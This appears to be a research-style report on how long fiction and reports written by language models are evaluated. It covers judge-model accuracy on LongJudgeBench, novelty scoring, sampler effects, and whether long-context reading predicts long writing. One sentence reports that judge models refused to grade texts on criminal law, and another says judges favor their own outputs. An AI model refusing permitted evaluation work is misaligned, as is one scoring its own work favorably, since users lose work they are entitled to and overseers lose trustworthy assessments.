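| Single judge score | a language model reads the story and gives it a mark | which pages earned the mark, and often the difference between two decent stories |
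| Pairwise preference | a model or person picks the better of two stories | how good either story is, and how large the gap is |
| Window-by-window grading | a model marks short passages separately | contradictions between passages, pacing, and clues that never pay off |
| Human readers | people read and rate the story | less than the others, if they read attentively, but they are slow and often disagree |

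The easiest way to grade a whole story is to have a judge give it a single score, but that score can carry very little information. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) had three models mark stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words on 14 aspects of creative writing, such as pacing. They told the models to use the whole scale from 1 to 10, but Qwen3-Next-80B gave a 10 in 93% of cases, so they dropped that model.

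The other two models spread their marks more widely but hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.206, where 1 is perfect, so only about a fifth of the variance in their average mark reflected differences between the stories.

*WritingBench* (2025) tries to make judge scores more specific by having a language model write five criteria for each prompt. Each criterion has a description and a scoring guide. A grant proposal might be graded on its budget, and a ghost story on its suspense. A separate critic model, fine-tuned for this kind of grading, then scores the text from 1 to 10 on each criterion.

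The benchmark covers six broad domains and 100 narrower ones. Liu and colleagues point out that some of its English prompts ask for a story in the style of a non-English writer, such as the Chinese poet Li Bai. These stories can read like translations, which makes them hard to compare with other English writing.

These criteria are based on the request and written before the story exists, so they can cover whether the ending resolves the plot but not details specific to the story, such as a locked trunk in chapter one.

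### Testing the judges themselves

To find out how far to trust a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with those of people. Most such tests have used short texts. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, list seven earlier ones in which the average text had at most 446 tokens. Their own test, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 judging tasks on texts that average 9,250 tokens. (This is not the Chen team that built LongBench Pro.)

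The judges were seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, with one of the seven, Qwen3-32B, run both with and without reasoning. Each judged the texts without help, then with written criteria (a rubric), with a reference text, and with both, except that the creative writing had no reference texts. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match those of the human experts:

| Material | Median length (tokens) | What the experts judged | Average accuracy of the judges (%) |
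|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to problems, with working | 1,693 | whether the final answer is right | 67.4 |
| Chinese research reports, plain text | 9,605 | coverage, insight, instruction following, readability | 64.6 |
| Creative writing | 2,179 | which of two texts is better | 57.8 |
| Computer science surveys | 35,949 | structure | 56.5 |
| Computer science surveys | 35,949 | content | 53.8 |
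| Medical reviews | 4,516 | which of two has more insight | 49.8 |
| Research reports with tables and layout | 9,610 | logic, presentation, bias | 44.6 |

Figures below 50% do not show that the judges did worse than chance, because a tie was a third possible verdict. If a judge gives two reports the same mark and the experts' marks differ even slightly, the judge is counted as wrong. Chen and colleagues also counted a judge as wrong when it gave no verdict, either because the texts exceeded its context window or because it refused the subject. Most refusals involved criminal law.

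Even so, the results were poor. The average over all 32 combinations of judge and setting was 56.4%, and only 12 combinations exceeded 60%. The best was Qwen3-Max with reference texts, at 67.4%.

Giving the judges a reference answer or a rubric improved their accuracy mainly on tasks with something definite to check. On the solutions, a reference answer raised average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7%. On the plain research reports, a rubric raised it from 54.8% to 70.8%. On creative writing, average accuracy was 57.7% without a rubric and 57.8% with one.

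A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it judged. Without help, GPT-5.2 averaged 46.1% over all the material, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B averaged 54.6% without reasoning and 49.8% with it. The strongest models of late 2026 were not tested. They may judge better, but these results give no reason to assume so.

Two of the scoring errors that Chen and colleagues describe involve long, well-organized answers that miss the point. In one, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, nearly all general background, with a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10 and the human experts gave it 5.87. In the other, a user asked about one of Anthropic's communication protocols, and the 14,000-token answer described a different feature with a similar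 name. Qwen3-Max gave it 8.85 and people gave it 5.37.

A judge that rewards the look of thoroughness could also overrate stories, even though a story has no central question to miss. It will probably give high marks to a story with neat chapters, plenty of description and very little plot.

### How good are the human verdicts?

Accuracy here is measured against the experts' judgments, but the experts did not always agree with each other. In the original study, agreement between the three annotators on the plain research reports was 68%. That figure and the judges' 64.6% measure slightly different things, but they are close enough to suggest that the judges did about as well on these reports as another human reader might.

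Some annotators may well have skimmed the reports with tables and layout, where the judges did worst. Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 for at least two people to rate each of 640 documents, which is under $1.80 per rating, and a typical document would take perhaps half an hour to read in full. The annotators' ratings did agree well with one another, however (0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

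Judges gave the medical reviews more attention. Eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology each compared 90 pairs of reviews. They were paid about 100 yuan an hour, 58,000 yuan in total, which works out to about 48 minutes per comparison, enough to read both texts properly. They still scored 49.8%, so careless annotation can't explain all the disagreement.

### The 263 pairs of creative writing

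The creative writing in LongJudgeBench comes from WritingPreferenceBench, a 2025 collection built to isolate taste. More than 20 models wrote several replies to each prompt, in eight kinds of writing, including fiction, poetry, scripts and humor. Filtering removed the roughly 15% of replies that had objective faults, and the rest were paired with replies of similar length, so neither text in a pair should win because the other has bad grammar, wrong facts or too few words.

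Eleven professional evaluators spent eight hours learning to apply the same scale, then rated replies from 0 to 3 on creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair of replies entered the collection only if at least two of its three raters preferred the same reply and the scores differed by at least one point.

Chen and colleagues sampled 263 pairs of stories in Chinese and English. The selection rules limited the sample to pairs where people saw a clear difference, so a good judge should find them easier than two stories picked at random.

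The judges saw each pair twice, with the order of the texts reversed the second time. A judge that always favors whichever text comes first will contradict itself, and many did. On a pair where that happens, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores exactly half. This makes it possible to work out from the published figures how each judge did on the pairs where its verdict held:

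| Judge, without help | Pairs where reversing the order changed the verdict (%) | Agreement with people, all pairs (%) | Agreement where the verdict held (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0 | 58.4 | 72 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 21.3 | 63.9 | 68 |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0 | 58.7 | 65 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 16.0 | 61.6 | 64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9 | 59.1 | 61 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6 | 55.9 | 57 |
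| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7 | 51.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0 | 52.7 | 55 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash looks mediocre overall, but when it chose the same text both times, it agreed with people on 72 of 100 pairs. Asking it twice and discarding contradictory answers would make it a more useful judge, but it would have to read everything twice and would give no verdict on most pairs. Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent of the eight judges, so a test of consistency alone would have ranked it first, but it agreed with people only slightly more often than chance.

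The median text in these pairs has about 2,200 tokens, or 1,600 words. The pairs therefore test how well judges recognize good prose in a short story or sketch. They provide no evidence about how well judges assess a text six times as long, where the plot also has to hold together.

Repeating the exercise with 10,000-word stories would take more than 1,000 hours of reading. At 250 words a minute, one person needs 80 minutes to read both stories in a pair, and three raters would have to read each of the 263 pairs.

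### Novelty, which a mark for quality leaves out

Judges and human raters usually see one or two stories at a time. They can't know that a model has given the same twist to 50 other users, so each copy may get a good mark.

*GENIE* (2026), from the University of Texas at Austin and New York University, measures how far a story differs from a set of other stories written for the same prompt. A model first proposes features that matter in creative writing, and the researchers settled on six: characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style. For each prompt, a model then writes questions, such as where the story takes place, and assigns each one to a feature. It answers the questions for every story, and another model rates how similar the answers are. The novelty of a story on one question is

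novelty = average over the other stories of (1 − similarity of the two answers)

and its novelty on a feature is the average over that feature's questions.

Suppose there are four other stories for the prompt that produced Ines, three also set in a harbor town and one on a space station. If identical answers have a similarity of 1 and unrelated ones 0, the novelty of her setting is its average dissimilarity from the others, (0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.25. If none of the four has a plot like hers, the novelty of her plot is 1. *GENIE* keeps these scores separate, so they show an unusual plot in an ordinary setting, which an average would hide.

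The researchers compared 4,500 stories by 18 newer models with 3,404 stories by 21 others, using 50 prompts. To test the measure, they rewrote stories to change only one feature, and the score for that feature changed. When they only paraphrased a story, the scores stayed about the same. People also rated the similarity of 3,000 pairs of answers. Their agreement with each other was 0.59, where 1 is perfect, and their agreement with the model was 0.66.

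A novelty score depends on the comparison set, which here contains only stories by language models, so a plot that human novelists had overused a century ago could still score as novel. Incoherent stories can also score as novel, so the researchers had to remove them before scoring the rest. The measure works best alongside a quality score, since either one alone can give the wrong stories high marks.

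### Grading by people, and models that favor their own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, had people grade models on tasks from its own work, using the standards it sets for its staff. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks, including drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected all of their work or sent it back for revision.

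Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that called for judgment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a simple one. A cluttered chart can contain every required number, so it could easily pass a checklist.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met the staff standard, including the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results. Most of Epoch's tasks are not long prose, so both rounds are only indirect evidence about long writing.

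Grading this way takes more work than running an ordinary benchmark. Using a model as the grader would save time, but models tend to favor their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more capable models favor their own work as much as weaker ones do, and sometimes more.

The bias doesn't always decide the outcome. In Wan and Chen's experiments, a DeepSeek model graded stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and it gave a higher average quality score to the stories Luna wrote in a single reply. Researchers can reduce the risk by using a judge from a company whose models are not in the comparison, but that doesn't help if all models have come to rate the same kind of prose highly.

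### To grade a long text, the judge has to read it

Long-context benchmarks exist because models often read long texts badly. When researchers use a model to grade long writing, they rely on this same unreliable ability, so the grades partly reflect how well the grading model reads. In the LongBench Pro study, models averaged below 49 out of 100 on the group of tasks that includes finding contradictions, even though they were told what to look for.

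Language models that judge stories sometimes misread them. Liu, Bahja and Lee had another model check the judges' comments on 50 of their stories, 14 per story from each of the two judges they kept. About 9% of one judge's comments and 17% of the other's made a claim that did not match the story. The checker's own reading mistakes also affect these figures.

If a judge overlooked the same share of every writer's faults, its ranking of the writers would still be right. But some faults are easier to see than others. A clumsy sentence is visible within one paragraph, while a contradiction takes two distant pages to notice. Suppose a judge catches 90% of clumsy sentences and 20% of contradictions in two invented stories:

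| | Clumsy sentences | Contradictions | All faults | Faults the judge finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7.4 |
| Story B | 4 | 8 | 12 | 5.2 |

Story A has fewer faults, but the judge will prefer Story B, which has smoother sentences even though its plot doesn't hold together. Training a model on such verdicts would teach it to write like Story B.

A judge that overlooks more flaws in longer texts also skews comparisons across lengths, because long stories seem to have fewer flaws than they do. Wan and Chen saw this when their judge read whole books.

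LongJudgeBench gives mixed evidence for this argument. Chen and colleagues compared the accuracy of four of the stronger judges on the shortest and longest quarters of the texts in each dataset. Accuracy generally fell with length on the surveys, the solutions and the reports with layout, but not on creative writing, where some judges did better on the longer pairs.

The surveys are the hardest for a judge to read, because it has to rank four at once, which together average about 115,000 tokens. A pair of creative texts has only about 4,400 tokens, which fits easily in any current model's context, yet the judges agreed with people less than 60% of the time on average. Poor reading therefore can't be the main reason judges mark fiction badly at that length. Models that read long texts better would presumably be better at judging whether a long plot is consistent, but they might not have better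 taste.

Some tests of judges are also circular. Chen and colleagues criticize a rival benchmark, Long-form RewardBench, because a language model produced most of the verdicts counted as correct. A judge can do well on such a test by making the same mistakes as that model.

### Shorter passages and fixed rules

One reply to the circularity argument is to give the judge less to read. Roush and colleagues had their judge grade passages of 1,500 tokens, which are short enough to read with little difficulty, and this was enough to show that the prose got worse. Some checks can follow fixed rules and need no judge. A program can count words, find repeated phrases and list every age given for Ines as reliably on page 300 as on page one.

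Both remedies lose the connections between distant parts of a story. A 10,000-word story is about nine passages of 1,500 tokens. Each passage can be good by itself even if a character dies in one and makes a phone call in a later one. A judge could catch this by comparing every pair of passages, but that takes 36 comparisons of 3,000 tokens each, or 108,000 tokens of reading, which is eight times the length of the story.

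The cost grows with the square of the length. A 100,000-word novel has about 89 such passages and 3,916 pairs, so the judge would read nearly 12 million tokens. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so judging one novel would cost about $117, compared with $1.33 for reading it once. Checkers such as ConStory-Bench's save money by pulling out the suspicious passages first and comparing only those, but the result then depends on how well a model finds those passages in the whole story.

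Comparing pairs of passages would still miss some faults. Three statements can contradict one another even when no two of them do, like the memos about Ms. Lee's timetable. Comparing pairs would also miss the locked trunk, because the story mentions it only once. To notice that, a reader has to finish the story and still remember the first chapter.

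## Whether good long-context scores predict good long writing

A judge has to read a long story well to catch its contradictions. The model that writes the story has to read it too, because its own earlier text soon makes up most of its input. It is natural to hope, then, that a model with a high long-context score will also write well at length. That hope can mean three different things:

- The models that score highest at reading also score highest at writing.
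- Training a model to read better makes it write better, or the reverse.
- A model cannot write well beyond the length at which it reads well.

Someone choosing a model for a novel needs rankings on long-context benchmarks to match rankings on long writing, including among the good models on the shortlist. A developer deciding how to spend a training budget needs to know whether training a model to read long texts also improves its long writing. A writer considering paying extra for a million-token window needs to know whether a model's ability to read long texts limits how well it writes them. Any one of these relationships could hold without the others.

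### The argument for transfer

Wu and colleagues treat the handling of long input as a requirement for long output, because a model has to refer back to what it has written and build on it. The argument has three steps:

1. A model chooses each new token by reading all the text so far.
2. Long-context benchmarks measure how well a model reads a long text.
3. So a model that scores well on them should keep track of its own story and stay consistent.

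Step 1 describes how language models work, but the objection to it is that a model writing a story reads its own work, including its mistakes, whereas a benchmark supplies a finished text, usually by a competent human writer. Suppose the model mistakenly makes Ines, the harbor pilot, 41 instead of 34 in chapter three. If it reads that chapter attentively, it will keep her at 41 in chapter four, so good reading can preserve a mistake as easily as a fact. Roush and colleagues think long outputs fail in roughly this way, with each badly chosen token moving the text a little further from anything the model met in training, until it can't recover.

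If that process explained most contradictions, they should become more frequent toward the end of a story. *Lost in Stories* reports that their number grows roughly in proportion to length, although its checker probably misses some late ones. In LongProc, models did worse on the later parts even when they were continuing a correct text, so some of the difficulty comes from reading a long text, even one without errors. Models that read long texts better should have less of that difficulty.

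The objection to step 2 is that a benchmark question tells the model what to look for, whereas the writer of chapter nine has to get Ines's age right without being asked about it. A model can also have a fact available and still fail to use it, as Du and colleagues found. *LEAPS* separates recalling facts from tracking a situation as it changes. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, recall stayed fairly level while tracking declined steadily. In a story, people move, die and learn things, so a test that mostly measures recall would overestimate how well a model writes stories.

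This objection applies to some benchmarks more than others. In one LongBench Pro task, a model must find the contradictions in a document without being told what they concern, which is much closer to a writer's position. But Chen and colleagues found models weakest on the kinds of task that include this one. A program can also prompt the model with the missing question, as ConWriter does with its checks before each scene.

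Step 3 assumes that a model that can stay consistent for 10,000 words will write 10,000 words. Developers teach the two skills with very different examples. LongAlign-10k, one of the long-input datasets that Wu and colleagues examined, trains a model to read a novella and reply with a paragraph. In LongWriter-6k, the average request has 262 words and the average reply has 5,333.

LongAlign-13B, a model from the same project as that dataset, may show the result. In *Lost in Stories*, it wrote only a fraction of the requested length and had the highest density of contradictions of the 21 systems in the results. It is a small model from 2024, so its training data is only one possible cause.

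This kind of training data is easy to change. The few thousand examples in LongWriter-6k were enough to get a small model to write more than 10,000 words. Such a small set could hardly have taught the model to keep a long text coherent, so most of that ability was probably there already, and skill at reading long texts may be part of it. But two models that read equally well can still write very differently if only one was trained on long replies.

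Even if all three steps hold, the argument covers consistency and nothing else. A model might remember every detail of a dull plot.

### Seven models with scores on both kinds of test

The claim about rankings is the easiest to check. Bai and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues don't compare LongBench v2 with LongWeave, the benchmark of long outputs with checkable answers, but they published results for some of the same models. The table below pairs the scores of seven models, all from 2024 and 2025. The LongBench v2 scores are from tests in which the models reasoned before answering. Each d² is the squared difference between a model's LongBench v2 rank and the LongWeave rank beside it.

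| Model | LongBench v2 (%) | Rank | LongWeave, all lengths (%) | Rank | d² | LongWeave at 8,000 (%) | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.3 | 1 | 54.6 | 1 | 0 | 42.3 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 51.4 | 2 | 42.3 | 4 | 4 | 25.0 | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 49.2 | 3 | 50.7 | 2 | 1 | 38.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 43.5 | 4 | 43.9 | 3 | 1 | 34.3 | 3 | 1 |
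| Llama-3.1-70B | 36.2 | 5 | 39.9 | 5 | 0 | 25.1 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.6 | 6 | 30.9 | 6 | 0 | 24.6 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 7 | 30.6 | 7 | 0 | 20.3 | 7 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6 across all lengths and 12 at 8,000. Spearman's formula then gives 1 − (6 × 6)/(7 × 48) = 0.89 across all lengths and 1 − (6 × 12)/(7 × 48) = 0.79 at 8,000. Seven models can be ranked in 5,040 orders, and only 31 of them give a correlation of 0.89 or more, so the agreement is very unlikely to be luck.

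All the disagreement comes from GPT-4o. It ranked second of the seven models in reading, but fourth on LongWeave overall and fifth at the longest setting. Without it, the other six models rank in the same order in every column and rho is 1. GPT-4o's LongWeave score fell from 56.2 at the shortest target to 25.0 at the longest, the biggest drop of any model. Its replies to the longest prompts averaged less than an eighth of the target length, so writing too little probably explains much of the drop.

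With only seven models, a single one can change rho a lot. At 8,000, GPT-4o scores 0.04 points below Llama-3.1-70B, and if their order were reversed, rho would be 0.89 there as well. Adding Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also has both scores, as an eighth model lowers rho to 0.83 overall and 0.74 at 8,000.

Differences in general ability could explain most of this agreement. The models range from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Among the six with a published size, parameter count has a rank correlation of 0.77 with the overall LongWeave score, even though it doesn't measure reading ability. LongBench v2 has a rank correlation of 1 with LongWeave for the same models, but six are too few to say how much better a predictor it is. A fairer test would also give the models a benchmark made of short questions. If that predicted LongWeave scores equally well, the long texts in LongBench v2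 would add nothing to the prediction.

LongWeave is also a weak stand-in for writing, because it mostly checks facts, order, code and format. For the same seven models, the correlation with LongBench v2 is 0.89 for putting shuffled paragraphs in order, which is largely a reading task, 0.86 for sales reports, 0.82 for biographies, 0.61 for news articles and 0.54 for repairing code. Of the three prose tasks, only news articles are scored partly on style, so the low correlation there is discouraging. With seven models, though, each of these correlations could change considerably if two models swapped places.

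### Reading scores and contradictions in stories

A second comparison gets closer to fiction. Eight models, or near-identical versions of them, have both a LongBench Pro score and a score from ConStory-Bench, the test in *Lost in Stories* that counts contradictions in long stories. Here a lower density of contradictions is better:

| Model | LongBench Pro score | Rank | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Rank |
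|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 1 | 0.305 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 72.6 | 2 | 0.113 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.8 | 3 | 0.541 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 67.0 | 4 | 0.559 | 6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 58.2 | 5 | 0.528 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 55.5 | 6 | 1.300 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.1 | 7 | 0.537 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 8 | 0.711 | 7 |

Rho is 0.67 across all eight models, but only 0.26 without Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which lead on both tests. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-32B are practically tied on writing, with 0.528 to 0.559 contradictions per 10,000 words, although their reading scores range from 51 to 68. In this sample, reading scores identify the two strongest models but are almost no help in predicting how the others write.

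The eight models also wrote very different amounts. ConStory-Bench's other measure rewards length as well as consistency, and its ranking of the models has a rank correlation (rho) of 0.52 with LongBench Pro's.

All the models in both tables came out in 2025 or earlier. Fewer 2026 models have been tested on both reading and writing, and the results are mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the ATLAS ranking for inputs up to 128,000 tokens, but fell far short of the requested length in Rajendhran and colleagues' longest stories. Claude Opus 4.6, which led ATLAS for inputs up to a million tokens, reached the requested length. Claude also scored far above Gemini on Jain and Velingker's search through random strings, reversing their order on ATLAS at up to 128,000 tokens. Whether Gemini's shortfall in story length counts against the ranking claim therefore depends on which reading test a buyer trusts.

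### The same cause can move both scores

The choice of sampler, as well as general ability, can make reading and writing scores rise and fall together. Roush and colleagues showed this by varying the sampler while keeping the models the same.

The widely used top-p sampler keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 90%, and discards the rest. A temperature above 1 shifts probability toward unlikely tokens, so top-p has to keep more tokens to reach 90%. At one point in a story by Llama-3.1-8B, top-p kept 4 tokens at a temperature of 1 and 51,845, a large part of the vocabulary, at a temperature of 2.

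A stricter rule called top-nσ avoids this. A model first gives each token a raw score, and top-nσ keeps every token whose raw score z satisfies

z ≥ z_max − nσ

where z_max is the highest raw score, σ is the standard deviation of all of them and n is a setting, usually 1. Temperature divides every raw score by the same number, which shrinks both sides of the comparison equally. So the rule keeps the same tokens at any temperature, three in the Llama example.

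With a strict sampler, scores hardly changed as the temperature rose. With loose samplers, reading and writing both got much worse:

| Test | What the model does | Loose sampling, temperature 1 | Loose sampling, higher temperature | Top-nσ, higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | reads up to 120,000 tokens and picks an answer | 36.6% | 25.6% (at 1.5) | 38.3% |
| LongProc | writes long structured output | 29% | 13% (at 1.5) | 29% |
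| LongBench-Write | writes articles and stories | 78 to 81 | 21 to 43 (at 2) | 80.6 |

The loose sampler in the first two rows is top-p, and the last row covers three loose samplers. Random guessing scores 25% on LongBench v2, so with top-p at a temperature of 1.5 the models did little better than chance.

Ranking these settings by their reading scores would give much the same order as ranking them by their writing scores. The models were the same throughout, so this agreement would come entirely from the sampler. Roush and colleagues confirmed the cause by choosing the pool of tokens at a temperature of 1 and applying the higher temperature only inside that pool. With this change, one version of top-p scored 25% instead of 1% on LongProc at a temperature of 1.5.

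The damage also extended beyond long texts. At a temperature of 2, coding agents using top-p fixed none of 100 software bugs, while the same agents using top-nσ fixed about half or more. But at the default temperature of 1, the samplers scored about the same on most tests, so this effect explains differences between published scores only where testers used unusual settings.

Reading and writing responded differently to length. Roush and colleagues hid 16 facts in novels of up to a million tokens and asked models to find them. At a temperature of 1.5, loose samplers lost more accuracy as the novels got longer. In the million-token novels, models found 59% of the facts with top-p and 75% with top-nσ. They attribute this to models' predictions becoming less certain as the text grows, which gives a loose sampler more chances to pick a wrong digit.

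In a separate test, models continued novels from points 2,000 to 128,000 tokens in. The gap in quality between strict and loose samplers was the same at every depth. So the amount a model had read had no measurable effect on how much the sampler hurt its prose, although it did affect how much the sampler hurt its answers.

### Training on one ability and testing the other

Two experiments bear on whether training carries over, one in each direction.

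LongWeave comes closest to testing whether skill at reading long texts carries over to writing them. Xiao and colleagues compared two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to versions with million-token context windows. Overall scores barely differed. The million-token versions did better when the target length was 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 tokens but worse at 8,000, where a benefit from long-context training should have been clearest. Xiao and colleagues blame the training data but did not test that explanation.

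The experiment gave the larger windows little opportunity to help, because the standard model could already take in the whole prompt. LongWeave's inputs go up to 64,000 tokens, and the LongBench v2 leaderboard lists a window of 128,000 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. A larger window also doesn't guarantee better reading. Chen and colleagues cite MiniMax-Text-01, which accepts up to 4 million tokens but scored 45.0 on LongBench Pro, below the 49.4 of GPT-4o, which has a window of 128,000. Xiao and colleagues' result is therefore evidence about how a larger window affects writing, and weaker evidence about how better reading would affect it.

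The evidence in the other direction, from writing to reading, is more surprising. In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write and then tested them on LongBench v2. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to imitate examples of good writing. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own replies and training makes the kinds of replies that earn high rewards more likely.

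The rewards came from comparing replies. For each writing request, Lei and colleagues collected replies from the model itself and from four stronger ones (Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1), and a judge model sorted them by quality. They kept 3,000 requests with a large gap between the best reply and the model's own, since those offered the most to learn. During training, the model's new reply was compared with the weakest reply on the list. A win earned 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. After each win, the next stronger reply replaced the beaten one, so each request got harder at its own pace. Judges tend to favor the text they see first, so Lei and colleagues always showed the model's reply second to make winning harder.

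Prompts in this training averaged under 1,000 tokens and replies could run to 10,000. None of the training involved reading a long document. These are the results, with writing scores averaged over three writing benchmarks:

| Model | Stage | Writing score | LongBench v2 (%) | Right answers out of 503 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | original | 69.9 | 29.6 | 149 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fine-tuned on writing | 82.2 | 27.6 | 139 |
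| Qwen2.5-7B | then reinforcement learning | 84.5 | 31.8 | 160 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | original | 65.4 | 30.2 | 152 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | fine-tuned on writing | 84.0 | 28.4 | 143 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | then reinforcement learning | 87.3 | 32.8 | 165 |

Fine-tuning produced by far the larger gain in writing, 12 points for Qwen and 19 for Llama, but made both models slightly worse at reading. This is the clearest case here of writing improving without better reading. Reinforcement learning added only 2 or 3 points to the writing scores, but it raised reading scores above where they had started. Lei and colleagues argue that writing a good long text requires a thorough understanding of what came before, so a model rewarded for the result has to develop that understanding, whereas a model that only imitates examples can copy their surface features.

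The reading gains over the original models are small, at 11 more right answers for Qwen and 13 for Llama. All six scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and correcting for guesses suggests that even the best of these models could answer only about one question in ten without guessing. At that level, luck can easily produce a difference of a dozen questions. The gaps of 21 and 22 questions between the fine-tuned and reinforcement-learned versions are better evidence, because they are larger and appear in both families.

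It is also unclear whether the models got better at reading long texts. Llama answered 13 more questions correctly overall, with 12 more in the shortest group (texts under 32,000 words), four more in the middle group and three fewer in the longest. Qwen, though, gained on the longest texts. Lei and colleagues give the models' context limit as 32,000 tokens, so the full text cannot have fitted for more than half of the questions.

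Longer reasoning might account for some of the gain. Llama's answers on LongBench v2 grew from an average length of 185 to 895 after all the training. On the official leaderboard, prompting the original Qwen2.5-7B to reason before answering raised its score from 30.0% to 35.6%, more than reinforcement learning achieved. But the same prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's score only from 30.0% to 30.4%. Length alone can't explain the gain, since the fine-tuned Llama also wrote long answers, averaging 790, and scored lowest of the three. In an example from Lei and colleagues, the fine-tuned model concludes that an event is missing from the text and gives up on it, while the reinforcement-learned model rechecks the chapters and corrects itself.

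Several variations tested with Qwen also all beat the original model, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular design. More fine-tuning on the same 3,000 requests left the score at 29.4%, while reinforcement learning with a different judge, a simpler reward or a simpler schedule gave between 31.0% and 32.2%. In both model families, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 1 to 2 points lower than the original models', so the models hadn't simply become better at everything.

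None of the variations applied reinforcement learning to a task other than long writing. If rewarding short math answers raised LongBench v2 scores by the same amount, the gain would come from reinforcement learning in general. Until someone runs that comparison, the result is a promising hint that practice at writing helps reading. It doesn't directly support the reverse, which people assume when they choose a writing model by its long-context score.

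### Whether the reading limit is also the writing limit

A model's context window limits how much it can write as well as how much it can read, but the 2,000-word ceiling on output in 2024 was far below what the windows of the time allowed.

A stronger version of the claim is that a model writes well only up to the length at which it reads well. If so, better readers should reach longer targets. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) includes LongBench-Write results for three related models, two of which also have LongBench v2 scores:

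| Model | LongBench v2 (%) | Length score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 50.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 36.2 | 50.8 | 80.3 |
| LongWriter-8B | no score | 77.4 | 82.2 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama is better at reading than the small Llama and got a much higher quality score, but its length score was almost the same. Fine-tuning the small Llama on long replies, which produced LongWriter-8B, raised its length score by 27 points and its quality score above the larger model's.

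He and colleagues make a bolder claim in an appendix, that LongWriter-8B accurately reached targets of up to 100,000 while most other models fell short. That is hard to reconcile with their main results, in which it averaged less than a third of a 20,000-word target. It still wrote more than any other model in that comparison, so the results support the claim that long-output training extends a model's range, but by less than the appendix suggests.

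Giving a model more to read doesn't reliably improve what it writes, either. *HoWToBench* (2026), a test of writing ability, sorts its tasks into Completion, Guide and Open. On Guide and Open tasks, models wrote about 1.4 and 6.1 more tokens, respectively, for each extra token of input, but their scores fell as either the input or the output grew. The correlation was −0.44 for the content and overall scores on Guide tasks. Tasks with more material may be harder, so this doesn't prove that the extra reading did harm, but the models didn't write better with the extra material.

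Contradictions in long stories also appear over distances that models can easily handle when reading. In ConStory-Bench, a fact and its contradiction are typically around 3,000 tokens apart in a 9,000-word story. The prose in Roush and colleagues' forced stories deteriorated within 16,000 tokens, far fewer than those models' context windows hold.

Difficulty reading long texts may still matter for a whole novel. GPT-5's score on Oolong, which tests counting across a long list, fell by nearly half between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. A 10,000-word story takes only about 13,000 tokens, near the low end of that range, while a 100,000-word novel takes about 130,000. If a model wrote such a novel in a single reply, its context during the last chapters would be so long that even strong 2025 models struggled with simple counting at that length. Wan and Chen's chapter-by-chapter system avoids the problem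 because the model seldom has to read the whole book.
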